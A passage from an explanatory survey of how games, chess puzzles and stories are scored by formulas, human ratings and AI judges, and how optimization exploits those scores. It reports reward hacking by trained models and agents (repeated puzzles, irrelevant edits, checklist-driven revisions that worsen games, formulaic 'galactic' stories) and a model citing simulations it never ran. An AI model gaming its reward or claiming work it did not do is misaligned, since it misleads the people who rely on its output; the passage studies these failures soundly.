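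Difficulty is also easier to simulate than fun. The news site Technical.ly reported that Isaksen and Nealen's work showed how small changes could have made Flappy Bird much more enjoyable. The simulation can predict how far a typical player will get in each variant, but a designer still has to decide how hard the game should be.

### Counting enemies in Mario levels

A score can sometimes predict people's ratings with almost no simulated play. *Understanding Mario* (Summerville, Mariño and colleagues, 2017) tested 89 measures on levels for Infinite Mario Bros, a clone of Super Mario Bros. Most of the measures describe features of the level itself, such as the number of enemies or the height of the power-ups. Volunteers had played 1,437 of the levels, each about a tenth of the usual length, and rated them from 1 to 7 for difficulty, enjoyment and visual appeal.

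To see how well they could expect any measure to do, Summerville and colleagues looked at two volunteers who had both rated 453 of the levels. One of them had also rated 38 levels twice.

| Quality | Best single measure | Its correlation with the ratings | Correlation between two raters | Correlation between one rater's first and second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Number of enemies | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
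| Enjoyment | Number of enemies | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Visual appeal | Power-ups (presence and position) | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Summerville and colleagues treat the correlation between the two raters as an upper bound on how well any measure can predict enjoyment. Counting enemies comes close to that bound.

But the true limit is probably higher, because a second rater's errors weaken the correlation with the first, and a count of enemies has no such errors. If each rating is a shared opinion plus an independent error, and the two raters' errors are about the same size, a measure that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at the square root of the correlation between the raters. For enjoyment this is √0.45, or 0.67, which is well above 0.42. For difficulty it is 0.89. These limits are rough because they are based on a single pair of people, and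 another pair might agree more or less.

Combining measures improved predictions of enjoyment. A linear formula built from the selected measures predicted the average enjoyment rating with an error of 0.68 points, compared with 1.04 for a neural network that other researchers had trained on the same collection.

The enemy count succeeded partly because the generator uses its difficulty setting to decide how many enemies to place, so counting the enemies partly recovers the setting. Summerville and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty in these levels may come mainly from enemies rather than from gaps or awkward platforms. Levels made hard by wider gaps would need a different measure.

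Using the count as a target would be riskier still. No level in the collection had more than 15 enemies, and within that range, enjoyment rose with the number of enemies. Summerville and colleagues' explanation is that people enjoy a level most when it has the right amount of challenge. If they are right, enjoyment must start to fall somewhere above 15 enemies, but a search rewarded for the count would keep adding them.

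Symmetry scores can also mislead. An earlier generator produced symmetrical levels that people found attractive, but in the new collection people preferred levels that the formula rated as less symmetrical. The formula adds up the differences between a level's four quarters, which tend to grow with the number of objects. An empty level therefore counts as perfectly symmetrical, and people disliked empty levels. The earlier generator had avoided this problem by comparing only levels with exactly the same objects. A search that rewarded asymmetry because of this correlation would clutter its levels.

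### Ratings are a proxy too

Human ratings also contain errors. Two of the levels on which Summerville and colleagues' predictions failed worst had received the highest possible difficulty rating from someone. One has a single enemy that is easy to dodge, and the other has no way to die. Other people rated both as extremely easy. The most likely explanation is that somebody read the scale backwards or didn't take the task seriously.

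Ratings of balance are especially hard to interpret because players see who won a match but not how likely each side was to win. Shields and colleagues saw winners gloat after random games in which one character was plainly weaker. One such winner called a game "the most balanced game we've played yet". In the survey, winners' and losers' ratings of balance did not differ significantly, though a study this small could have missed a moderate difference. When an experienced player meets a beginner, both may also mistake the gap in skill for an imbalance in the rules. Having each pair swap characters and play again would help separate the effects of skill and imbalance.

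Knowing who made a game may also affect its ratings. Michael Cook's ANGELINA, a program that designs whole video games, provided an early test in December 2013. It became the first program known to enter a game jam, a contest in which people make a game within a few days. ANGELINA evolves levels, object placements and rules in separate populations, and evaluates each candidate by how well it works with candidates from the other populations. Given a phrase as a theme, it finds models, sounds and music online to match.

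In *The ANGELINA Videogame Design System, Part II*, Cook, Colton and Gow describe entering two of ANGELINA's games in Ludum Dare 28, a contest whose entrants rate one another's work. They said that a program had made To That Sect and asked raters to ignore this. They entered Stretch Bouquet Point without disclosing its origin, and edited ANGELINA's commentary on the game to correct the grammar and remove any hints that a program had made it. The table gives each game's rank among 780 entries, where a lower number is better.

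| Category | To That Sect (disclosed) | Stretch Bouquet Point (undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 500 | 551 |
| Fun | 515 | 543 |
| Innovation | 282 | 525 |
| Mood | 180 | 479 |
| Audio | 211 | 444 |
| Graphics | 441 | 520 |
| Theme | 533 | 545 |
| Humour | 403 | 318 |

The disclosed game ranked higher in every category but humour. Cook and colleagues point especially to innovation, because they thought neither game was particularly innovative. The comments on the archived entry, *To That Sect* by gamesbyangelina (2013), support their view that people were rewarding the program. One player wrote that just using a program earned the game "a lot of points for innovation", and another wrote "Maximum innovation" after praising the algorithm.

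The comparison cannot show how large the bias was, because the two games were different. In To That Sect, the player collects ships and avoids flying statues under a black sky, and many comments praised its creepy atmosphere. The atmosphere could explain much of the game's lead in mood and audio. One person who called the statues creepy had rated the game before realizing that a program had made it, and stood by the rating afterwards. A clean test would show the same game to two randomly chosen groups and tell only one group that a program had made it.

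Even with disclosure, people did not find To That Sect much fun. It received 3.15 out of 5 for mood and 2.80 for innovation, but only 1.92 for fun and 2.37 overall, and it ranked only 28 places above the undisclosed game for fun. If raters were generous to the program, it was mainly about qualities they could credit to the program or the game's atmosphere. Several said the game itself was too simple.

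Cook and colleagues concluded that asking people to rate the work of automated designers was unreliable for the time being, and expected the bias in favour of such games to disappear as they became common. They also cite earlier evidence of prejudice against creative software, so the bias could go the other way. Either bias would distort a score fitted to people's ratings, because the score would reflect how raters feel about automated designers as well as what they like in games.

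## Learned models and language models as judges of interest

Browne used players' preferences to set the weights in Ludi's score, but he still had to think of the 57 measures himself. A judge model removes that step, because it learns which features matter from examples of human work or opinion that the researcher supplies. Once trained, it takes a game, or a description or recording of one, and outputs a judgment that a search can use as its score.

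A judge model's ratings need to agree with people's, both on ordinary games that weren't selected for their scores and on games that a program has altered to raise the rating. Agreement on ordinary games doesn't guarantee agreement on altered ones. The formula based on the simulated novice agreed with people's ratings on ordinary games, but the card game with a single scoring card shows that it would fail on altered ones.

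### A forest that recognized human games

Maurer and Guzdial (2021), in *Adversarial Random Forest Classifier for Automated Game Design*, tried to learn a score from finished games alone, without ratings. They used eight human-written arcade games in the Video Game Description Language and eight more that a program assembled at random. They turned each game into a list of 413 numbers. The first 53 described the rules, mostly by counting each kind of object, collision and ending, and the other 360 recorded what stood on each square of the level.

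They then trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to tell the two sets apart. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers and assigns the game to one of the sets. The score was the share of trees that classified a game as "human". A search changed one rule or a small part of the level at a time, always moving to the version with the highest score, until a game scored above 95 per cent.

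Once the search had produced eight such games, Maurer and Guzdial retrained the forest to distinguish them from the eight human-designed games, then repeated the cycle. They borrowed the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations while another learns to detect them. They hoped each of the five rounds would teach the forest to detect subtler signs of human design.

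The resulting games fell short of human quality. An MCTS player completed six of the eight human games and a random player completed three, but the two completed the same number of generated games in every round. MCTS usually made fewer moves, but Maurer and Guzdial attributed this mainly to their five-minute limit, because MCTS takes longer per move.

The forest had learned superficial signs of human work. Many of the generated levels contained exit signs, which often mark the goal in human games. They were also full of blocks, because the most common immovable object in the human levels was a background tile and the list of numbers didn't distinguish background from walls. Qualities missing from the list were unconstrained. It didn't record how many points a collision was worth, and in one round the average result exceeded 33,000 points, compared with about 5 in the human games. In a version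 that also left out the conditions for winning and losing, most of the games that the players completed ended when a timer ran out.

Retraining caused another problem, which a simplified example can show. If human and generated games carry equal weight in training, the ideal score for a game with a certain feature is

D = h / (h + g),

where h is the share of human games with that feature and g is the share of generated games with it. Suppose 80 per cent of human games have an exit but only 10 per cent of random games do. A game with an exit scores 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and a game without one scores 0.2/1.1, or 0.18, so the search adds exits until every generated game has one. After retraining, a game with an exit scores 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and a game without one scores 0.2/0.2, or 1. The score now rewards the search for removing exits.

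Maurer and Guzdial saw a milder version of this. The advantage of MCTS over the random player tended to grow towards the middle rounds and then shrink, which they attribute to the forest neglecting features that the generated games already had. They suggest keeping some random games in the training data. In the example, if half of the generated games are random and half come from the search, a game with an exit scores 0.59 and one without scores 0.31, which restores the right order.

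More human games would also help, but even a perfect classifier of this kind would still measure resemblance to existing games. It would score a copy of Frogger high and a good game of an unfamiliar kind low, because the training data did not record which games people enjoyed.

### A language model as a filter for boring tasks

A language model learns from far more than sixteen examples, and its training text includes much writing about what people find interesting or dull. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed using this knowledge to choose practice tasks for a learning agent.

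They argue that hand-written formulas for novelty or diversity consistently fail because a program can satisfy them with trivial variations. An agent in a kitchen could spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and takes a little practice. Rewarding learnability doesn't prevent this, because p(1 − p) depends only on the agent's success rate, p. The hundredth arrangement scores as high as the first if the agent succeeds at both equally often.

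OMNI weights each task by how fast the agent's success rate on it is changing. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to pick out which of the others people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001, which practically removes that task from training.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They designated 15 tasks as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones with larger numbers, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. If the agent were improving at the same rate on all 105 feasible tasks, the boring ones would take up 86 per cent of its practice without the filter and 0.6 per cent with a perfect filter. The table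 shows how many tasks the agent learned to complete at least a fifth of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned | All tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress, with GPT-3 as the filter | 14 | 82 |

The agent with the filter learned more of the boring tasks too, presumably because an agent with better basic skills can also repeat them.

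GPT-3 did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' own classification. But this only shows that GPT-3 agreed with Zhang and colleagues, who had decided that repeats were boring and had given the model examples of how to choose. In further tests, they replaced the repeats with combinations of two tasks or with synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and the GPT-3 filter again worked well. All of this filler is easy to recognize. The list of tasks was also fixed, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a program searches for tasks that the judge wrongly approves.

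In another experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen, such as finding the coffee machine, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned more tasks this way than when a program generated them at random. Most of the random tasks were too hard, however, so the result mainly shows that GPT-4 could suggest tasks the agent could learn.

OMNI's successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check after a task has been written, on the reasoning that evaluating something is often easier for a model than producing it. The archive of earlier tasks soon becomes too long for a language model to read at once, so the program retrieves the most similar ones and asks a model whether the new task is interesting by comparison. This can keep repeats out of the archive, but a slightly altered version of a famous game would pass as new if the archive had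 nothing like it, unless the model recognized the original.

### Fairness and fun before anyone has played

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on the 121 row-making games from their study of the simulated novice. More than 450 people had judged these games without playing them, with about 20 people answering each question about each game. Each model received nearly the same instructions and answered 20 times.

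To judge fairness, people and models estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was, assuming reasonable play. Collins and colleagues combined these estimates into the first player's expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. For 78 of the games, they could calculate the result of perfect play or estimate it from MCTS games that always ended the same way. The table shows how much of the variation in those results each judge's estimates explained.

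| Judge | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| People | 62% |
| Random playouts | 39% |
| MCTS | 89% |
| GPT-4, answering at once | 31% |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 38% |
| o1 | 50% |
| o3 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 82% |

GPT-4 did no better than random playouts. OpenAI's later models, which reason at length before answering, did much better.

Agreement with people improved from GPT-4 to o3 and then declined with GPT-5, although GPT-5 was closer to perfect play. In one version of tic-tac-toe, the second player places two pieces on their first turn. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, rated this game a certain win for the second player (−1.00), whereas people rated it nearly even (−0.15).

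A designer might want one model to give both an expert's answer and a beginner's. When Collins and colleagues asked the models for the result of optimal play instead of reasonable play, o3's estimates became about as close to the solved results as GPT-5's. GPT-5's estimates hardly improved, and it was difficult to make the model answer like a beginner.

Changing the amount of reasoning could reverse a model's judgement of which player a game favours. In one game on a 5×5 board, three in a row wins, but the first player may win only on a diagonal. GPT-5's average estimate was −0.63 at the low reasoning setting, −0.21 at medium and 1.00 at high. A search that used the low setting to save money would treat this game as favouring the second player.

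The other question was how fun each game would be, and everyone could define fun as they wished. Models that answered at once matched people's ratings poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, but the ratings of more advanced ones were not consistently closer to people's. Collins and colleagues think this is because a judge has to choose which qualities make a game fun, estimate each one and combine them, and models can differ at every step. Nearly all the written reasoning they examined mentioned challenge and strategic richness, but only 48 per cent of Llama 3.1's answers mentioned balance, compared with 86 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

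The models judged fun largely by analogy. DeepSeek R1 compared the game with a known one in 98.5 per cent of its answers about fun, and worked through a sequence of moves in only 10.8 per cent. The analogies could be misleading. R1 gave four in a row on a 4×9 board 38 out of 100 after reasoning as if pieces stacked in columns, as in Connect 4, though the rules allow a piece on any empty square. It also cited "simulations" in which the first player won about 75 per cent of games, but it had no tool for running any.

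Even perfect agreement on this question would cover only expected fun. People also disagreed with one another, and their ratings for some games formed two separate clusters. Averaging hides these clusters, and most of the models failed to reproduce them.

### Asking people after they have played

In *AAAWorld*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people who had played the games. They asked AI coding agents to build small three-dimensional browser games, each using the core mechanics of a commercial game. Sixty-three people then tested 979 playable versions. Before each test, they read about the commercial game and watched a video of it. Afterwards, they rated from 0 to 100 how close the new version came to the original's quality. Removing outliers left 11,794 ratings, at least ten for each version.

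GPT-6 Astra scored each game automatically by operating it in a browser and checking it against a list of 41 items. These scores averaged 84.8, compared with 39.9 for the players' ratings. They were also a poor guide to how players ranked the games, with a rank correlation of only 0.17. Unreliability in the players' ratings doesn't explain the low correlation, because their average ratings had a reliability of 0.73, so a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about √0.73, or 0.85.

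With a correlation of 0.17, picking the best of 100 games by checklist score would yield a game that players rate, on average, only about 0.4 standard deviations above a typical one, assuming both scores follow a normal distribution. Picking by the players' ratings themselves would yield a game about 2.5 standard deviations above.

The correlation fell to 0.025 among the 715 versions that scored 80 or more on the checklist. A narrower range of scores inevitably weakens the correlation, but under the same assumption it would have fallen only to about 0.13. The checklist could identify broken games, but it barely predicted which of the working ones people would like better. GAVEL's threshold of 0.5 had a similar weakness.

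Zhou and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter judge on the players' ratings. It scored a game from 16 images from a recording of someone playing it. On versions of 25 commercial games that it had not seen in training, its average error was 7.5 points, compared with 30.5 for an untrained model of the same size. But its rank correlation with the players' ratings was nearly the same as the untrained model's (0.383 versus 0.380).

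The two results are compatible because a judge can reduce its error by shifting its whole scale. If it gives every game 30 points too many, subtracting 30 makes the scores accurate but doesn't change the order. Search depends on the order, so a program that always keeps the better of two games would have gained almost nothing from this training. The ranking did improve on a second set of 25 commercial games, from 0.29 to 0.40, so a larger test might show a modest benefit. A smaller judge that played the games itself improved from 0.27 to 0.32.

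The players' ratings are limited evidence of lasting interest because half of the sessions had at most 73 seconds of active play. That is long enough to notice clumsy controls but far too short to learn whether a game has depth.

### Games revised to please the judge

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when a program tries to raise a judge's score. GPT-6 Astra built 15 games with each of two coding tools, then revised all 30 in three rounds. In one version of the experiment, it received the latest checklist report before each revision, including every item on which the game had lost points. In others, it received brief notes from experienced developers, players' ratings and comments, or only general instructions to add content, test and polish. The researchers then used new player ratings to check whether the games had improved.

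| Feedback | Change in checklist score | Change in players' rating |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| Checklist report | +4.0 | −3.4 |
| Developers' notes | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +2.9 | +5.1 |

The checklist report produced the largest gain in checklist score and the only substantial fall in players' ratings. Revision alone doesn't explain the fall, because players rated the games about the same when Astra revised them with only general instructions. Random error in the checklist doesn't explain it either. Across all 979 versions, higher checklist scores went with slightly higher player ratings, so the revised games should have improved a little if that relationship had held. Instead, the revisions raised the score in ways that made the games worse, which is the more damaging form of Goodhart's law.

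The players also graded each game's stability, playability, visual quality and feedback to the player's actions. Of the 120 grades for the 30 original games, 88 were B or better on a scale from S (highest) to D. After the revisions based on the checklist, only 60 of those 88 were still B or better, compared with 68 after revisions based on general instructions and 80 after those based on players' comments. Playability declined most, with only 9 of its 22 good grades still B or better. The checklist revisions also raised only 7 of the 32 grades below B to B or better, compared with 24 for general instructions. Items that a program can check in a browser apparently drew attention away from the problems that people noticed.

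Players' feedback may have outperformed the checklist partly because players liked seeing their own suggestions adopted. When Zhou and colleagues excluded people who had earlier given feedback on the same game, the gap in the final ratings fell from 8.9 to 3.7 points with one coding tool and from 7.9 to 5.0 with the other.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGAME*, describe a related failure, in which an agent that repeatedly tests and repairs its own game can fix the few situations its tests cover and leave bugs everywhere else. Their system, RSIGame, therefore keeps adding tests. In each round, one agent decides which part of the game to examine, a second plays that part, a third edits the code and a fourth checks whether the edit worked. The agents add new problems to a shared checklist as the game develops. A separate monitor compares whole versions of the game and keeps the best one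 so far, so a bad round can't destroy earlier progress.

To measure the result, Wu and colleagues used a scoring guide that the agents never saw. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, applied it to recordings of each game, and games that ran received

0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A,

where M stands for mechanics, D for depth, V for visuals and A for art. Games that GPT-5.5 had built in one attempt averaged 50.3 over 140 tasks. An earlier refinement method, with the same limits on rounds and tool use, raised this only to 50.7, while RSIGame raised it to 64.5.

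Hiding the scoring guide prevents the agents from working through it item by item, as Astra could with its checklist. But art and visuals account for nearly two thirds of RSIGame's improvement under the formula's weights. Art rose by 19.9 points, while depth rose by 8.6. The depth score is also a language model's opinion of a recording, and the program that builds the game supplies the inputs for that recording. It does not measure whether stronger players keep beating weaker ones.

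A hidden judge is also less independent if it shares the visible judge's mistakes. Collins and colleagues found that language models that didn't reason before answering agreed with one another about fairness more closely than they agreed with people, even when the models came from different companies. If both judges overrate the same kind of game, the agents can exploit the error without seeing the hidden judge's score. Ratings from new players would expose this, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. That experiment involved only three rounds of revision, while training a model against a judge can involve many thousands of attempts to raise the score.

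### Models that rate their own work too highly

Using the same model to design and judge games can also introduce self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

The damage from a judge favoring its own model's work depends on how a program uses the scores. Suppose the judge adds 10 points to every game the same model designed. If that model designed all the candidates, every score rises equally and the ranking stays the same. If people designed some of them, a human design has to be more than 10 points better than the model's to win. If the program accepts every game that scores above 70, it will accept a game by the model that deserves only 61. But the bonus is probably not constant.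 If it is largest for the work most typical of the model, a search will drift towards the model's habits even when the model designed every candidate.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on records of successful game development. With RSIGame, its games scored 61.4, compared with 50.3 for GPT-5.5's first attempts. The judge was also Qwen3.8-27B, so part of that lead could be self-preference. Their comparisons of the same designer before and after refinement are less vulnerable to this bias, because a constant bonus would cancel out.

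A strict checklist may leave less room for this bias. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra applied the checklist to its own games and to those of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On the 30 tasks in the easiest group, it gave its own games an average of 82.0 and Opus's games 86.8, so its scores show no sign of favouring its own work. But the players ranked Astra's games higher, with 46.6 for Astra and 40.9 for Opus. Players are not necessarily neutral, though, and Ludum Dare's raters had seemed to reward ANGELINA for being a program.

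## Training large models on aesthetic rewards

Reinforcement learning puts far more optimization pressure on a judge than three rounds of revision do. A generative model produces a batch of artefacts, the judge scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that it produces artefacts like the high-scoring ones more often. Evolutionary search, by contrast, changes the games in its population but usually leaves the mutation program as it was. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models that produce chess puzzles, stories and pictures.

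### Measuring surprise in a chess puzzle

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues trained a network with 200 million parameters on more than four million puzzles from the chess site Lichess. The network writes a position symbol by symbol, as a language model writes text. About 99 per cent of its positions were legal, but only 0.22 per cent met the researchers' definition of a puzzle, which requires a unique and counter-intuitive solution.

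Both tests use the chess engine Stockfish. A solution is unique if the best move gives a much better chance of winning than the second-best. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, rebuilt the test and give a formula for this chance. If c is Stockfish's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, the chance on a scale from −1 to 1 is

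w = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)) − 1.

The values for the two moves must differ by at least 0.5. If the best move leaves the player three pawns ahead and the second-best leaves the game level, the difference is just over 0.5 and the position passes. If the two moves leave the player six and three pawns ahead, both probably win, so the difference is only 0.3 and the position fails.

The test for counter-intuitiveness measures how deeply Stockfish has to search before it first picks the winning move. If d is that depth and v is the value of any piece the move captures (9 for a queen), the score is

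r = 0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9,

and a position needs at least 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish first picks it at depth 7 or later. A move that captures a queen has to stay hidden until depth 13, presumably because people look at captures first. The idea is close to Browne's skill trace, which compares a player with a copy that searches twice as much. Here a shallow search stands in for a person's intuition about one position, and a deep search for the truth.

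Feng and colleagues chose the weights using 84 positions that they had labeled counter-intuitive or ordinary. On 41 further positions, the formula's average precision was 0.74, where 1 means that every counter-intuitive position ranks above every ordinary one and a random order gives about 0.55. Search depth alone did equally well, so the term for captures added almost nothing. The researchers also used these 41 positions to choose between formulas, which somewhat inflates the result.

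Across about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty but only 0.02 with popularity, so it gives almost no indication of which puzzles users like.

### One puzzle, over and over

The first reward used only these tests. A position that passed both received 1, any other legal position received 0, and an illegal one received −2. Feng and colleagues added a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next symbols. After several hundred training steps, nearly every position passed, but the model kept producing the same puzzle. Later it produced mostly illegal positions.

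Nothing in the reward discourages repetition. If the model produces position s with probability p(s) and the position earns R(s), the average reward is

Σ p(s)R(s).

The average reward is 1 whether a model spreads its output over a million good puzzles or repeats a single one. Raising the entropy bonus kept the model from collapsing into repetition, but the average reward never rose above 0. The model crowded the board with pieces, which made the positions less predictable without making them puzzles.

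Feng and colleagues withheld the reward from repeats, whereas Hom and Marks gave games extra points for being different. They first rejected positions that the model had generated with too much certainty, which slowed the collapse but didn't stop it. They then also required each new puzzle to be at least six edits away from earlier ones, with an edit being roughly a change to one piece. Training became stable, but when the researchers looked at the puzzles, they found that the model had a new exploit, which was to keep the same tactic and solution and change unrelated pieces.

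GAVEL's unused dice could create a similar false difference by moving a game into an empty cell of the archive. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes the same exploit in school mathematics, where a language model given a bonus for varied responses produced the correct answer and then added random text. When the researchers weighted variety by how closely the response resembled the question, the model learned to add random text that was superficially on topic. The exploit did not appear when a reward model scored the entire response.

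For chess, the repair was to compare solutions as well as boards, so that the first move of the solution also had to differ. Feng and colleagues added three checks for realism:

- A position earned nothing if it had more pieces of any kind than a normal game starts with. Without this rule, more than 30 per cent of the generated puzzles had extra pieces. With it, about 5 per cent did.
- The model paid a penalty for drifting away from the version trained on Lichess.
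- The training batches included some of the best Lichess puzzles.

With these checks, training remained stable for about 5,000 steps. After that, reward and variety began to swing in opposite directions, as if training were alternating between optimizing one and the other.

Another exploit used positions that let the defender give a series of pointless checks, which make the position more complicated for an engine without making the idea more surprising. Hom and Marks's winning game also benefited from an engine's weakness, but their score was meant to measure balance. The chess score deliberately rewards moves that the engine is slow to find, so checks that delay the engine can raise it directly. None of the added safeguards detects these pointless checks.

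### What the chess players thought

Training raised the share of positions that passed both tests from 0.22 to 2.5 per cent, slightly above the 2.1 per cent of Lichess puzzles that pass. The share with a unique solution stayed at around 20 per cent, so nearly all the gain came from solutions being harder to find. Three standard checkmate patterns disappeared from the model's puzzles because the Lichess examples of them weren't counter-intuitive enough to earn a reward.

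Eight strong players then rated ten puzzles from each of four sources, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Creative | Fun | Counter-intuitive | Difficult | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 | 2.41 | 2.53 |
| Trained model, chosen by score | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.59 | 2.28 |
| Booklet, chosen by people | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 | 2.39 | 2.59 |

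The fairest comparison is between the trained model and Lichess, because in both cases a program picked the highest-scoring puzzles from a million positions, with the same mix of tactical themes. The players found the trained model's puzzles more creative and more fun, but less realistic. This is a success for the reward, although ten puzzles per source is a small sample.

The booklet beat the chess books for creativity and fun, but human selection played a large part in that. Its puzzles came from several generation methods, and experienced players kept only a few of the 50 highest-scoring puzzles for each theme. Without that selection, the trained model's puzzles scored below the book puzzles on all five qualities.

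*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) gives three well-known chess authors' opinions of the booklet. All three admired a puzzle in which White sacrifices both active rooks and then makes a quiet queen move to the far corner, which prepares an unstoppable attack and guards against Black's checks. Otherwise, they rarely agreed on which puzzles were best. They found some trivial or unrealistic and wished for the depth of traditional compositions. Grandmaster Jonathan Levitt wrote that the compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level" but showed the potential to reach it.

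### Whether the repair held

Selkee and colleagues tested similar checks on a different kind of model, which fills in the symbols of a position in any order. In their first training run, they rewarded acceptable positions in proportion to their counter-intuitiveness. In the second, they chose parts of the best move at random and made the model build a position around them. This prevents the model from answering every request with the same puzzle, because a position in which a bishop sacrifice wins doesn't satisfy a request for a rook move.

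| Model | Unique | Counter-intuitive, among unique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.7% | 0.93% | 0.41% |
| First run | 38.0% | 2.23% | 0.85% |
| Second run | 66.2% | 0.36% | 0.23% |

The first run doubled the yield of puzzles, but the positions began to grow more alike after 3,000 steps and the model later collapsed. The figures come from a version saved at step 3,500. In the second run, the model did not collapse in 25,000 steps, but it ended up producing fewer puzzles than it had before training.

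The second run's reward probably explains part of this. An acceptable position earned 1 point plus 20r for being counter-intuitive, but r averaged less than 0.01 among positions with unique solutions and the right theme, so that bonus averaged less than 0.2. The model improved mostly at what earned the most reward, as the share of positions with both a unique solution and the requested theme rose from 22 to 42 per cent, which was the researchers' main aim. Puzzles on the same theme still relied on similar ideas. Selkee and colleagues changed the reward and fixed the move in the same run, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

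### Stories that please a reward model

No engine can test a story, so researchers use judge models. The most common kind, a reward model, learns from pairs of texts in which people have marked the one they prefer. It gives each text a number r, fitted so that the probability of people preferring text A to text B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that such models tend to favour long responses and those that end with commentary explaining or praising the response. In a model trained on an ordinary reward model, this commentary made up 22 per cent of the average response length. With a different reward model and training method, responses were about a third shorter and the commentary made up only 4 per cent, less than in a model trained only to imitate good examples.

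*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) also reports a success, with a small model trained on a language model's yes-or-no verdicts. It achieved excellence rates between 92 and 97 per cent on three evaluation metrics, better than several much larger models, including GPT-4o. Yes-or-no verdicts generally worked better than a reward model's continuous scores, possibly because a text that has already passed can't score higher by exaggerating the qualities the judge rewards. But the first chess reward was also nearly pass-or-fail, and the model trained on it still repeated one puzzle.

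*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tracks a language model through 200 steps of training to write fiction. The reward model was trained on readers' preferences between stories. At each step, the language model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, and training favoured stories that scored above the average for their prompt.

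The reward kept rising, but scores on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model could not detect this repetition because it scores each story separately, and a single story about a galactic empire may be good. Comparing the 16 stories for each prompt doesn't help either, because once they all share a theme, it no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage.

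The model's written reasoning also changed, although the reward model never saw it. The share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the internet forum that the prompts came from, rose from 1 per cent to 59 per cent during training. Naming the forum may have helped the model write what the forum's readers like, or it may have been a habit that happened to accompany high-scoring stories without improving them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

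Baldo and colleagues' fix adds penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 stories with their scores and looks for bad habits in the high-scoring ones. If it finds a new habit, it adds a description to a list. A smaller model then checks every later story against the list, and each match lowers the story's score by half a point. The large model found 15 habits in fiction, including circular, pseudo-profound dialogue, sentimental epilogues and powers that grow to a cosmic scale.

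| Training | Reward model's score, late in training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Taken at face value, the difference of 1.26 in the reward model's scores means that readers would prefer the stories written without penalties 78 per cent of the time, but the benchmark gives higher scores to the stories written with them. The penalties prevented most of the decline on the benchmark, where scores fell 1.6 points from their peak instead of 4.1. However, no readers took part in this evaluation. The benchmark's judge was the same language model that wrote the penalties, so the higher scores may only reflect the removal of habits that this model marks down. In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, two other judge models confirmed the improvement,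 but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for fiction.

The counselling experiment also tested whether a better reward model would solve the problem. The researchers retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 new ones that showed the exploited habits. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. When they trained a new counselling model against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the model's bad habits differed from those of the earlier one.

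The nearest counterpart is Maurer and Guzdial's search for human-looking games, where retraining the judge didn't stop it from rewarding superficial features either. Their judge had learned from very few games, so poor data could easily explain its failure. But the counselling reward model still had many exploitable flaws after learning from tens of thousands of judgements by clinical psychologists.

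### Where judges and readers part

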